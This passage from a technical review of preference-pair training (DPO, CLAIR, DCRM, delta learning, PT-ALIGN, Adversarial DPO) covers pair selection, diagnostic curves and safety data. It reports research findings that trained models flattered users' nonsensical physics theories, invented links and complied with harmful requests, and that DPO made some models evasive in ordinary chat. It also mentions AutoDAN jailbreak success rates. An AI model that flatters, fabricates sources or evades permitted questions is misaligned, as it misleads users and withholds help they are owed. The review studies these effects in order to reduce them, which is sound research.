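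Filtering by CHES requires no change to the loss and only one pass over the dataset, but the version that worked best for Razin and colleagues discarded 95% of the pairs, which would leave a developer with 20 of 400 persona pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs at all. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and introduces pairs in a planned order, and it outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term on Llama-3-8B. This weakens the case for heavy filtering in general training, but it does not justify keeping a pair of refusals whose label is meaningless.

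*Aligning Where It Matters* (Li, 2026) applies the loss only at the first token where the two outputs differ, which guarantees that the margin at that token grows. Li designed this for recommendation systems, where the model writes a short code for a product and the early parts of the code carry most of the meaning. The café owner's two answers first differ after "Three busy weeks are a good start", where one continues with "but" and the other with "and". Training on that word alone would avoid interference from the rest of the text, but the model might learn little beyond using "but" there.

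Ren and Sutherland tried to prevent squeezing by making the bad outputs more likely before pushing them down. They ran SFT on both the good and the bad outputs, then ordinary DPO. Compared with a model given the usual SFT, this model lost slightly more often than it won before DPO. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The bad outputs in their datasets were often decent answers, but those from a negative persona would be cruel or flattering. The same procedure would first teach the model to behave that way under the plain prompt, then rely on DPO to undo it. That risk seems hard to justify when other remedies exist.

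On-policy bad outputs, sampled under the plain prompt, are probable enough under the model that training against them causes less squeezing. Kim and colleagues recommend training in rounds, with new outputs and a new reference model each time, so that the data match the current model. Sampling takes more compute and seldom produces examples of rare flaws. It also doesn't prevent the displacement caused by similarity between good and bad outputs, since the pairs that halved Llama's refusal rate were on-policy.

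Early stopping takes the least effort, and it works with every loss. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trained a model with DPO on HH-RLHF and found that, as the model moved away from the reference, its accuracy at ranking unseen pairs kept improving, while its win rate against the reference rose to a peak and then declined. A developer who watched only the ranking accuracy would have trained well past the best model. But the win rate may peak before the flaw is gone, in which case the developer needs to change the pairs or the loss.

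For a small persona dataset, it is reasonable to first remove pairs in which both outputs refuse or both show the flaw, then run DPO with a small SFT term and stop when the generated answers stop improving. If the good outputs still become less likely and worse answers replace them, DPO-Positive or DPO-Shift is worth the extra tuning.

### Which curves to plot

The loss and the margin look normal in every failure described above, so the developer has to plot the good and bad outputs separately. Each plot should show the change in log probability from the reference model, divided by the number of tokens so that long answers don't dominate, on both training and held-out pairs. An average can hide a minority of pairs that are going wrong, so the developer should also plot the share of pairs whose good output has become less likely.

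Two more curves show where the probability is going. The first tracks the probability of reworded good outputs that never appear in training. Ren and Sutherland found that this fell faster than the probability of the good outputs, because training directly raises the probability of only the exact training text. If an SFT term keeps the good outputs level while the rewordings fall, the model is memorising particular sentences. The second curve tracks the total log probability of the model's most likely token at each position in a good output, which rises steeply when squeezing sets in.

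None of these replaces reading what the model writes. At regular intervals, the developer should generate answers to plain prompts and have a judge model record how often the flaw appears and how often the answer is better than the reference model's. With little extra work, the developer can also measure the answers' length and count refusals and repeated phrases.

| Good outputs | Bad outputs | Other signs | Likely meaning | What to do |
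|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall | Flaw becomes rarer | Training is working as intended | Continue until the win rate stops rising |
| Rise | Rise more slowly | Flaw unchanged or more common | The model is learning what the two outputs share | Reduce the SFT term, or check that the pairs show the flaw |
| Level | Fall a long way | Other tasks get worse | The SFT term is hiding a push that is too strong | Lower the learning rate or stop earlier |
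| Fall | Fall faster | Rewordings hold up and answers improve | Benign displacement | Continue, and keep reading the answers |
| Fall | Fall faster | Flaw or its opposite extreme becomes more common | Catastrophic displacement | Return to an earlier checkpoint and inspect the pairs with high CHES scores |
| Fall | Fall faster | Favourite tokens rise steeply and phrases repeat | Squeezing | Stop earlier, or use bad outputs that are more likely under the plain prompt |
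| Any | Any | Ranking accuracy rises while the win rate falls | The model is fitting the pairs at the expense of its own answers | Use the checkpoint with the highest win rate |

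## Selecting pairs that teach the intended difference

A pairwise loss rewards any consistent difference between the good and bad outputs, intended or not, so the developer has to decide how different the two should be. Very different outputs let the model learn easy shortcuts, such as length or formatting, while very similar ones leave little to learn except the trait but can cause likelihood displacement.

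### Minimal edits

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the good and bad outputs in a pair should differ only slightly. If they differ in ten ways, the label doesn't show which difference made one better. Their method, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), uses an answer from the model being trained as the bad output. A stronger model then improves that answer with as few changes as possible to produce the good output. In one pair, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the count and kept the outline, but it also added a line about Paris as a culinary capital, so even a minimal edit can change the tone.

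To test the idea, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. The table shows the share of tokens the two outputs have in common and the gain in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The gains are for the best of 18 checkpoints on the June 2024 version of the test.

| How the pairs were made | Shared tokens | Gain with the best loss | Gain with DPO |
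|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, revised by GPT-4 Turbo (CLAIR) | 43% | 7.65 | 0.55 |
| Two of the model's own answers, ranked by a judge | 39% | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| Answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| Own answer against a fresh one from GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 2.45 | −5.00 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the good outputs in both the first and last rows. When it wrote fresh answers instead of revising, DPO made the model worse, and the best result came from SFT on the good outputs alone. This is fairly direct evidence that uncontrolled differences do harm. The evidence that CLAIR beats ordinary sampling is weaker. With DPO, CLAIR's pairs improved the model much less than the judged pairs did on the June test, and about as much on the August version (5.05 against 5.20).

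CLAIR did best with a loss from the same paper, anchored preference optimization (APO), which specifies the direction in which each output should move. In the notation used for the earlier losses, the version called APO-zero is:

−σ(β[G − G₀]) + σ(β[B − B₀])

A fall in the good output's probability always raises the first term. DPO lacks this protection, and on held-out pairs the probabilities rose early in DPO training and then fell. Closely matched pairs therefore seem to need a loss that supports the good output, which fits the earlier evidence on displacement. A second version, APO-down, lowers both outputs and the bad one faster:

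σ(β[G − G₀]) − σ(β[(G − G₀) − (B − B₀)])

It is meant for good outputs that are worse than the model's usual answers. It did best on the answers from other models, where about 80% of the good outputs came from models weaker than the one being trained.

The two outputs in a pair can be even more similar when the aim is narrow. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a 2026 paper on models with deliberately planted quirks, describes pairs whose outputs differ only in one false fact, and others whose outputs mean the same except that the good one mentions Italian food. Flattery affects a whole answer, so a developer cannot isolate it as cleanly.

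### Measuring useful difference

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score that rewards a clear difference in quality and penalises every other difference. The name stands for distance-calibrated reward margin. Let R be the good output's reward minus the bad one's, according to a reward model, and e the number of token edits needed to turn one output into the other. The score is:

DCRM = (σ(R) − 0.5) / (e + |G₀ − B₀| + 1)

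The score's numerator is zero when the outputs are equally good and approaches 0.5 as R, the gap in quality, grows. The denominator is the number of edits plus the difference in log probability under the reference model, plus 1. If R is 2, there are 50 edits and the log probabilities differ by 20, the score is 0.381/71, or 0.0054. With the same R, 400 edits and a difference of 100, it is 0.0008.

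Huang and Goyal compared three common ways of making pairs. For Llama-3.2-1B, ranking the model's own samples with a reward model gave the highest average score and raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 14.2% to 22.8%. Ranking outputs from two other models in the same way gave a lower average score and raised the win rate to 20.0%. Always labeling the output of the stronger of those two models as good gave the lowest scores and reduced the win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%. The stronger model used more emojis, and the trained model learned to use more of them too.

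Across many such datasets, the correlation between DCRM and the improvement in win rate was 0.59. The edit count alone had a correlation of −0.51, the difference in log probability −0.55 and the reward margin 0.43. Combining the three measures improved the prediction only a little, and both measures of distance predicted the improvement better than the reward margin. Huang and Goyal also scored every combination of existing samples with DCRM and used the scores to choose pairs, which improved results in all the settings they tested. For Llama-3.2-1B's own samples, turning one response into the other took 18% fewer edits in the new pairs, and the reward margin was 15% smaller.

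DCRM needs two changes for persona data. General reward models measure overall quality, so R should come from a judge's score for the trait. The developer also needs to set a minimum R. Two near-identical refusals with an R of 0.2, five edits and a log probability difference of 1 would score 0.0071, higher than the clear pair above. DCRM has no term for displacement and would rank such a pair first.

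### Which bad outputs teach the most

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that the usual method of choosing the highest-scoring sample as the good output and the lowest-scoring as the bad one stops working as the number of samples grows. They drew 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives some of the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

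| Good output | Bad output: lowest of 200 | Bad output: two deviations below the mean | Bad output: at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 37.7 | 38.8 | – |
| One deviation above | 39.2 | 44.9 | 36.0 |
| Two deviations above | 42.6 | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| Highest of 200 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 |

When the good output was strong, using the lowest sample as the bad one lowered performance by about five points. Those pairs also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. For the bad output, an average answer worked almost as well as one two standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position matters less than avoiding the extreme. Pairs with too small a gap between the two outputs also did badly. For large samples, Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend using the best of all the answers as the good output and the lowest of only five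 as the bad one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

A grovelling answer from a negative persona model is probably further from the model's usual behaviour than any of those 200 samples. By analogy, a moderately flattering answer should work better as the bad output, though Xiao and colleagues did not test personas.

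Whoever builds the pairs must also decide how many bad outputs to use for each good one. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that good answers to a prompt resemble one another, while bad ones go wrong in many ways. Its method, Self-Contrast, keeps one trusted answer per prompt and samples 32 or 64 more from the model. It then removes those most similar to the trusted answer, since they may also be good, and takes the bad outputs from the rest.

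To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose the gradients of good outputs have a variance of 1, those of bad outputs have a variance of 9, and the two are independent. Averaging over five complete pairs gives a variance of (1 + 9)/5 = 2. One good output with nine bad ones gives the same variance, 1 + 9/9 = 2. Adding more bad outputs helps less and less, because the single good output still contributes a variance of 1. Even an unlimited number of bad outputs could do no better than ten complete pairs, which give (1 + 9)/10 = 1.

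Experiments on Mistral-7B showed similar diminishing returns. On a test set from HH-RLHF, the win rate was 78.5% with one unfiltered bad output, 82.3% with one filtered, 83.7% with eight and 85.5% with sixteen. On general chat prompts from UltraChat, the MT-Bench score rose from 6.75 with one bad output to 6.88 with eight, then stayed level. Filtering contributed at least as much to the gain as the extra bad outputs did.

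Self-Contrast discards pairs of similar answers and CLAIR deliberately creates them, but the two methods do not really conflict. Self-Contrast has no judge, so similarity is its only evidence that a supposedly bad answer may be good. That reason for discarding a similar pair no longer applies once a judge has confirmed the label.

Near-miss bad outputs have also worked outside conversation. *DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) made wrong answers to grid puzzles by slightly altering the correct grid or the rule behind it. Adding DPO on these pairs after SFT raised a Qwen3 model's score from 96.3% to 97.0% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark and from 30.8% to 33.1% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. These gains are modest, and each DPO score is the best result from several methods of making the wrong answers.

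Even a well-made pair is of little use if the model has already learned what it teaches. Zhang, Wang and colleagues criticise selection by reward gap for this reason in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026). They estimate how large a gradient each pair would produce in the current model and favour the pairs with the largest gradients. A developer training in rounds can apply the same principle by replacing requests that the model no longer answers with flattery.

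### How good the good output has to be

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues tested whether a model can improve by learning from answers worse than its own. They took Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed SFT, and trained it with DPO to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 3B model was about as capable overall as Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They always counted the larger Qwen model's answer as good, so they didn't use a judge to label the pairs.

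Tülu's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on its developers' preference data, which used answers from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. In another test, all the good outputs came from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SFT on those outputs lowered Llama's average from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Let s, c and r be the cosines of these angles for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher, so that 1 is perfect. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, which cancels any errors they share. A small step improves the student if:

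(c − r)(1 − s²) > s × n

Here n measures how closely the remaining difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. If s is 0.8, c is 0.6 and r is 0.3, the left side is 0.108, so the student improves as long as n is below 0.135, even though both teachers are worse than the student. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so n is usually near zero. The condition fails if the errors are related. For example, a student that already writes too much will write even more if the stronger teacher is wordier than the weaker one.

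Geng and colleagues trained a student model on outputs from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to measure how much the quality gap between good and bad outputs matters. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse, both with good outputs from the 72B model and bad ones from the 32B or 14B model. The probability of both outputs fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the bad outputs were so much better than the student's own outputs that training pushed it away from good behaviour.

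The quality of the good outputs mattered only up to roughly the student's own level. Good outputs from the much weaker Qwen 1.5B gave smaller gains, but those from models far above the student added little further improvement. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) as taking the opposite view.

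The experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports that opposing view more than its headline about bad outputs suggests, because a better good output helped when the gap between the two outputs stayed the same. With the good output two standard deviations above the mean and the bad one at the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 47.8% of comparisons. With the good output at the mean and the bad one two deviations below it, the model won 38.8%. The higher pairing also did better for the other three models, by about two to four points.

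The two sets of results may differ because most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks have correct answers, whereas in AlpacaEval a judge picks the answer that reads better. The student can imitate a well-written answer more easily than it can acquire new knowledge. Character training is closer to AlpacaEval, so it is sensible to require that a good output be at least as helpful as the model's ordinary answer, and to use the best one if several pass.

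### Pairs in recent open models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used delta learning in its open model family Olmo 3. For the reasoning version, it paired good outputs from Qwen3 32B with bad ones from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Further SFT on the 32B model's answers had made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast with the 0.6B model's answers still helped. In the 7B version, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 57.6 to 62.7, while the score on an instruction-following test fell from 77.9 to 75.9. Ai2 filtered the good outputs for unsuitable topics and mentions of other companies' models, but did not filter the bad ones.

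The ordinary chat version combines such pairs with pairs ranked by a judge, and each added something to the other. According to slides from RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, the team deliberately included weak models among those the judge compared and used the worst response as the bad output. SmolLM3, another open model, used a similar arrangement. LLM-jp-4 uses its own ranked samples instead.

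The slides also list problems, including a model that introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Filtering for names removes the most obvious signs of authorship but leaves the writing style.

### Length, style and authorship

Geng and colleagues showed that training on a trivial difference between good and bad outputs can have a large effect on a model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. They trained it with DPO on pairs in which the good output had three headings and the bad one had two. The trained model averaged 81.1 headings per answer, turning almost every word into one. When they trained it on pairs in which both outputs had three headings, the average was 6.1. The model had learned to increase the number of headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example. If the good outputs in a persona dataset are consistently a little longer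 or blunter than the bad ones, the trained model may become much longer or blunter than any of the examples.

Length is the best-known shortcut. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied several preference datasets, including RLCD's, and found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. RLCD's prompts contained no instructions about length, so a developer cannot assume that an instruction about one trait leaves the others unchanged.

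Curci and colleagues give a formula for the strength of such shortcuts. Suppose a feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share p of good outputs and a share q of bad ones, and the two outputs are written independently. Someone who sees only that feature and guesses which output is good will be right with probability:

½ + ½|p − q|

If 70% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones contain a list, guessing that outputs with a list are good and the rest are bad is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two sources doesn't reduce this figure. An average can also hide the problem. Suppose good outputs use lists in 60% of answers about business and 20% of those about family, and bad outputs do the reverse. Over the whole dataset, lists don't distinguish good outputs from bad. But within each topic, the presence or absence of a list is enough to classify an output correctly 70% of the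 time, and the model can detect the topic.

Curci and colleagues then trained several models on pairs from one larger and one smaller model, as in delta learning. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average when trained on its original judged dataset, but lost 0.1 when trained on the two-model pairs. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. Two OLMo models wrote answers of similar length, but their styles still differed enough to tell them apart. On mathematics questions, a classifier that saw only formatting ranked a random good output above a random bad one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. Using pairs drawn from nine models, without a judge, improved the average for three of the four trained models, but the judged dataset still did better.

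These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who had matched the performance of judged datasets on two models with seven or eight billion parameters. Curci and colleagues used pairs from other sources and trained other models, most of them smaller or already trained as chat assistants. Neither paper isolates the cause. Whether a fixed pair of models works evidently depends on which models are in the pair and which model is trained on their outputs.

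The formula also applies to personas, because a single positive prompt and a single negative prompt act as two fixed sources, even when the same model answers both. Rewording the prompts helps only if it also varies their side effects.

### Tracing a behaviour to its pairs

Ai2 published Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, which let outsiders search about 260,000 pairs for unintended lessons. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, tried to predict what DPO would teach before running it.

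They first passed both outputs of every pair through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped features that tend to occur together, and grouped pairs whose outputs discuss similar things. Within each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a concept appeared in the good outputs than in the bad ones, and subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset. If the result was large, they predicted that training would strengthen that concept. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, these predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed. A similar method for concepts tied to particular kinds of request explained 58%, partly because many of those groups each made up only about 0.1% of the data.

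The search found pairs in which the good output complied with a harmful request, often presented as fiction, and the bad one refused. DPO on Dolci did make models more compliant with such requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives stranger examples. The trained model praised users for nonsensical theories of physics, although tests of general flattery showed almost no change. It supplied more links on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented. It also became more likely to write stories in which a character's flatulence kills fish, because one group of pairs labeled such stories good and polite refusals bad. Ai2 points out that researchers knew to test for harmful compliance, but nobody would have thought to test for stories like these.

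Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* used a probe, a small classifier applied to the hidden states of OLMo 2 7B, to find the pairs responsible for a rise in harmful compliance. Retraining without those pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, while retraining with their labels swapped cut it by 78%, which suggests that many had been labelled the wrong way round.

Other behaviours were harder to remove. For the flattery about physics, the best correction that Bhalla and colleagues tried gave no statistically reliable improvement. They also filtered out one group of questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. DPO on related stories may have strengthened a habit from the earlier SFT data, which contained many more examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that many broad behaviours also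 came back when SFT used only coding or reasoning examples, with refusal the main exception. Tracing therefore seems to work best when a limited set of pairs directly rewards the behaviour, which may not be the case for a diffuse persona.

A dataset of a few hundred persona pairs is small enough to read in full, so mislabelled pairs are easy to find. Slight differences between the good and bad outputs that recur across the dataset are harder to see, and a reader needs counts to detect them.

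### A selection procedure

The example below uses invented numbers to apply these findings to training against flattery. A developer has 60 requests and four pairs of instructions for each, which gives 240 pairs.

| Step | Removed | Left | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check both outputs together | 58 | 182 | 21 bad outputs didn't flatter, 14 good ones did, 17 bad ones invented facts, and 6 good ones were worse than the model's ordinary answer |
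| Match length and format | 44 | 138 | One output was over a fifth longer, or only one had a list |
| Remove near-duplicates | 18 | 120 | 11 pairs repeated another pair, and 7 had almost identical outputs |
| Balance across requests | 40 | 80 | No request may supply more than two pairs |
| Test for surface differences | 0 | 80 | The developer repairs the pairs instead of removing them |

First, a judge model reads the request, both outputs and the model's ordinary answer. It scores flattery from 0 to 4, and the pair passes if the good output scores at most 1 and the bad one at least 3. Scoring each output separately would miss pairs that also differ in something other than flattery, such as the 17 pairs with invented facts.

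The length limit in the second step applies to each pair separately, so it can miss a small but consistent difference. If every good output were 10% longer than its partner, all the pairs would pass, and length would identify the good output every time. The developer therefore also counts how often the good output is longer. Here it is longer in 71 of the 138 pairs, which is close enough to half.

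Some near-duplicates are reworded copies of the same pair. They give one lesson too much weight, and comparing embeddings will find most of them. Others are pairs whose two outputs are almost identical, which risk displacement. The developer removes these only if the difference between the outputs is also trivial, because changing one word can turn sound advice into flattery.

The remaining 120 pairs come from 48 requests. Fourteen of these supply four pairs each, twelve supply three, six supply two and sixteen supply one. A limit of two per request leaves 80 pairs. The other 12 requests have no pairs left, so the developer should find out whether they share a subject, such as health, on which the model refused to flatter. If they do, that subject needs new instructions, or it will be missing from the training data.

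In the last step, the developer trains a simple classifier to pick the good output using only surface features (length, lists, bold text, punctuation, and whether the answer ends with a question). The developer must leave out the words themselves because they would reveal praise and agreement, which the pairs are meant to differ in. All pairs from the same request go together into either the classifier's training data or its test data, so that it cannot succeed by memorizing requests.

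The classifier picks the good output in 71% of test pairs. With 80 pairs, guessing would score between 39% and 61% about 95% of the time, so this result is unlikely to be chance. The cause is that 44 good outputs (55%) end with a question, while only 10 bad ones (12.5%) do. By Curci and colleagues' formula, this difference is enough to explain the whole 71%. Asking a question can be part of candid advice, but a model trained on these pairs might end every answer with one.

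The developer adds "do not end with a question" to both instructions and regenerates the affected outputs. Afterwards, 12 good outputs and 10 bad ones end with a question, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 51%. The new outputs have to pass the first four steps, because the added instruction may also have changed the length or softened the criticism.

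## What harmful examples add to safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or to answer them without doing harm. Developers can do this by fine-tuning the model only on good outputs, meaning refusals and careful answers. Adding harmful answers takes more work and creates a dangerous dataset. RLCD's harmlessness results don't show whether the harmful examples are worth adding, because the comparison with good outputs alone also changed the training method. Testing this requires an ablation, an experiment that removes the harmful examples and keeps everything else the same. Few studies include one, and those described here use models with at most 13 billion parameters.

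### With and without the harmful answers

*Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a clean ablation. In its method, PT-ALIGN, the model writes its own safety data. The model writes requests in ten categories of harm, such as fraud and privacy violation, and answers each request twice, once under rules for a harmless assistant and once under rules for a harmful one. People supplied fewer than 50 annotations, although another model, Gemini-1.0-pro, wrote the seed requests and sample answers. The resulting dataset has 16,020 requests, each with a harmless and a toxic answer.

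PT-ALIGN trains on the harmless answers with the SFT loss and on the toxic ones with an unlikelihood penalty weighted at 0.4. The penalty starts at the first token where the two answers differ, so it skips any opening words they share. Without this exemption, the model's score on a helpfulness test fell from 81.4% to 78.0%.

The table shows the results for LLaMA2-13B, a base model. A separate model scored the generated answers for harm, and lower scores are safer. The last two columns come from a multiple-choice test in which the tested model picks the better of two answers.

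| Training | Harm score | Harmlessness questions | Helpfulness questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 74.1% | 81.4% |
| SFT on the harmless answers only | 0.43 | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| PT-ALIGN | 0.30 | 98.3% | 81.4% |
| KTO on the same data | 0.44 | 89.7% | 78.0% |
| DPO on the same data | 1.12 | 77.6% | 79.7% |

Training on the harmless answers alone produced 93% of the fall in the harm score. The toxic answers seem mostly to have protected helpfulness, but the difference was only three questions out of 59 (48 correct versus 45). The choice of loss mattered more. DPO also used the toxic answers, but its model was less safe than the one trained without them. DPO normally follows SFT, so a base model was probably a poor starting point for it.

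Xu and colleagues also tried AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It succeeded 29.4% of the time against the original model, 5.1% against Meta's chat version and 0.5% after PT-ALIGN. The comparison leaves out the model trained only on harmless answers, so the toxic answers may account for little of the improvement.

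An earlier method, D2O, gave the harmful answers a larger role. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, noticed that the answers people had marked as preferred in safety datasets were often toxic themselves. They kept only the rejected answers, from PKU-SafeRLHF, and had the model write its own good ones under instructions to behave morally. For each bad output they used 11 good ones and averaged over them:

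−log σ(β × average of (Gᵢ − Gᵢ₀) − α(B − B₀))

Gᵢ is the log probability of the i-th good output, and α and β were both 0.1. This is DPO with an average in place of the single good output, so one harmful answer among the 11 does little damage.

They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, and measured harmfulness with a reward model that gives safer outputs lower scores. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

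| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.6 |
| SFT on the self-written good outputs | −1.44 | −13.53 | 27.0 |
| DPO on the same good and bad outputs | −2.97 | −11.88 | 38.6 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.7 |

Adding the bad outputs made the model safer and avoided the loss of knowledge, but the training method also changed, as with RLCD, so the table doesn't show how much the bad outputs contributed. D2O was also safer than DPO but less helpful. Removing the good outputs instead, which turns the loss into NPO, gave a harmfulness score of −0.91, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the original Alpaca in 34% of comparisons, compared with 62% for D2O.

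### Toxic paraphrases

The harmful and harmless texts in PT-ALIGN differ in almost all of their content. In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Klein and Nabi (2024) wanted harmful and harmless text to differ only in tone, as when one person calls an essay worthless and another suggests improving it. They had an uncensored version of the chat model Vicuna-13B paraphrase ordinary sentences several times, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with added toxicity. The data consist only of sentences, with no user requests.

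Their loss compares perplexities. A text's perplexity is one divided by its typical token probability, so text whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Let c be the average perplexity of the neutral paraphrases of a sentence. Each paraphrase with perplexity φ gets a closeness of e^(−|φ − c|), and the loss is:

−log [N / (N + αT)]

N is the total closeness of the neutral paraphrases, T is that of the toxic ones, and α is a weight near 1. Suppose two neutral paraphrases have perplexities of 10 and 12, which makes c 11 and N about 0.74. A toxic paraphrase with a perplexity of 11 has a closeness of 1, and with α at 1 the loss is 0.86. If training raises its perplexity to 16, the loss falls to 0.01. The loss would also fall if the toxic paraphrase became far more probable than the neutral ones, because closeness drops in either direction. Presumably the toxic paraphrases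 usually start out less probable, so training makes them less probable still.

Klein and Nabi gave Mistral-7B toxic statements to continue and used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. For the original model, 33.1% of continuations were toxic. Training on both toxic and neutral paraphrases cut this to 4.3%, while training on neutral paraphrases alone raised it to 65.1%. Training on toxic paraphrases alone cut it to 0%, but only because the model wrote strings of single characters.

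This is the largest effect of removing the bad outputs in any of these studies, and it occurred because the model trained on neutral paraphrases copied more of its toxic input. Fine-tuning on refusals would not cause that problem, so the result is weak evidence about safety training for assistants. The method did compare well with DPO, which left 7.4% of continuations toxic on the same model, although that figure varied by about three points between runs. With Llama-2-7B, toxicity fell from 76.9% to 11.4%, but the continuations lost most of their connection to the input, a loss that Klein and Nabi associate with degenerate text.

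Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via the Diversity of Toxic Samples*, compared toxic and safe answers and found that the toxic ones are diverse, with their own specific features. Their framework, DivDetox, draws varied and personalised toxic answers from the model across several categories and trains against them with a modified loss, Scaled Contrastive DPO. They report that it works across model sizes and detoxification tasks. The reasoning is similar to that behind Self-Contrast, which is that answers can go wrong in many ways. A developer who uses only one toxic persona may teach the model to avoid little more than the insults that persona uses most often.

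### Less evasion, slightly more toxicity

A model can become safe by evading every awkward question. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, measured evasion separately from toxicity and found that harmful examples helped mainly by reducing evasion.

They first fine-tuned Llama2-7B on ordinary conversations and on about 8,000 in which a chatbot had given an unsafe reply. The unsafe ones carried a control token, a marker that lets the developer switch the toxic behaviour on. For each new conversation, the model then wrote two ordinary replies and, with the marker, one toxic reply. A larger chat model decided which ordinary reply was good and which was bad. The loss adds a second margin to DPO's:

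−log σ(m + γ[(G − Gₜ) − (T − Tₜ)])

Here m is DPO's scaled margin between the two ordinary replies, and T is the log probability of the toxic reply. Gₜ and Tₜ are the log probabilities that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the good and toxic replies when the marker is present. The second margin therefore measures how far the model has moved from its own toxic mode.

Kim and Lee trained the same starting model with plain DPO, in effect an ablation of the toxic replies. They used GPT-4 to judge the results on 772 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and on ordinary chat.

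| Training | Toxic when provoked | Evasive when provoked | Evasive in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.3% | 31.7% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 2.7% |

The model trained without the toxic replies was less toxic, though only by about eight conversations. It was also four times as evasive in ordinary chat. Kim and Lee argue that ordinary preference labels mix many criteria, so a vague reply is an easy way to do fairly well on all of them, while a toxic reply shows the model exactly what to avoid. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the two runs used different values of β and different numbers of passes through the data, each was run only once, and even the DPO model had seen toxic conversations during SFT.

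### When a stronger model writes the good answers

PT-ALIGN, D2O and Adversarial DPO all take their good outputs from the model being trained. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that having a better model write the good outputs instead left models much easier to jailbreak.

They fine-tuned six open models with seven or eight billion parameters using SFT that included safety data, then trained them with DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Only the source of the pairs varied. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful test prompts for which GPT-4o gave the model's reply the worst possible rating. For the two columns on the right, a reward model picked the best and worst answers.

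| Model | GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | Human-labelled pairs | Best over worst from 11 models | Best over worst of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 22 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 27 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 66 | 35 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 41 | 39 | 29 |

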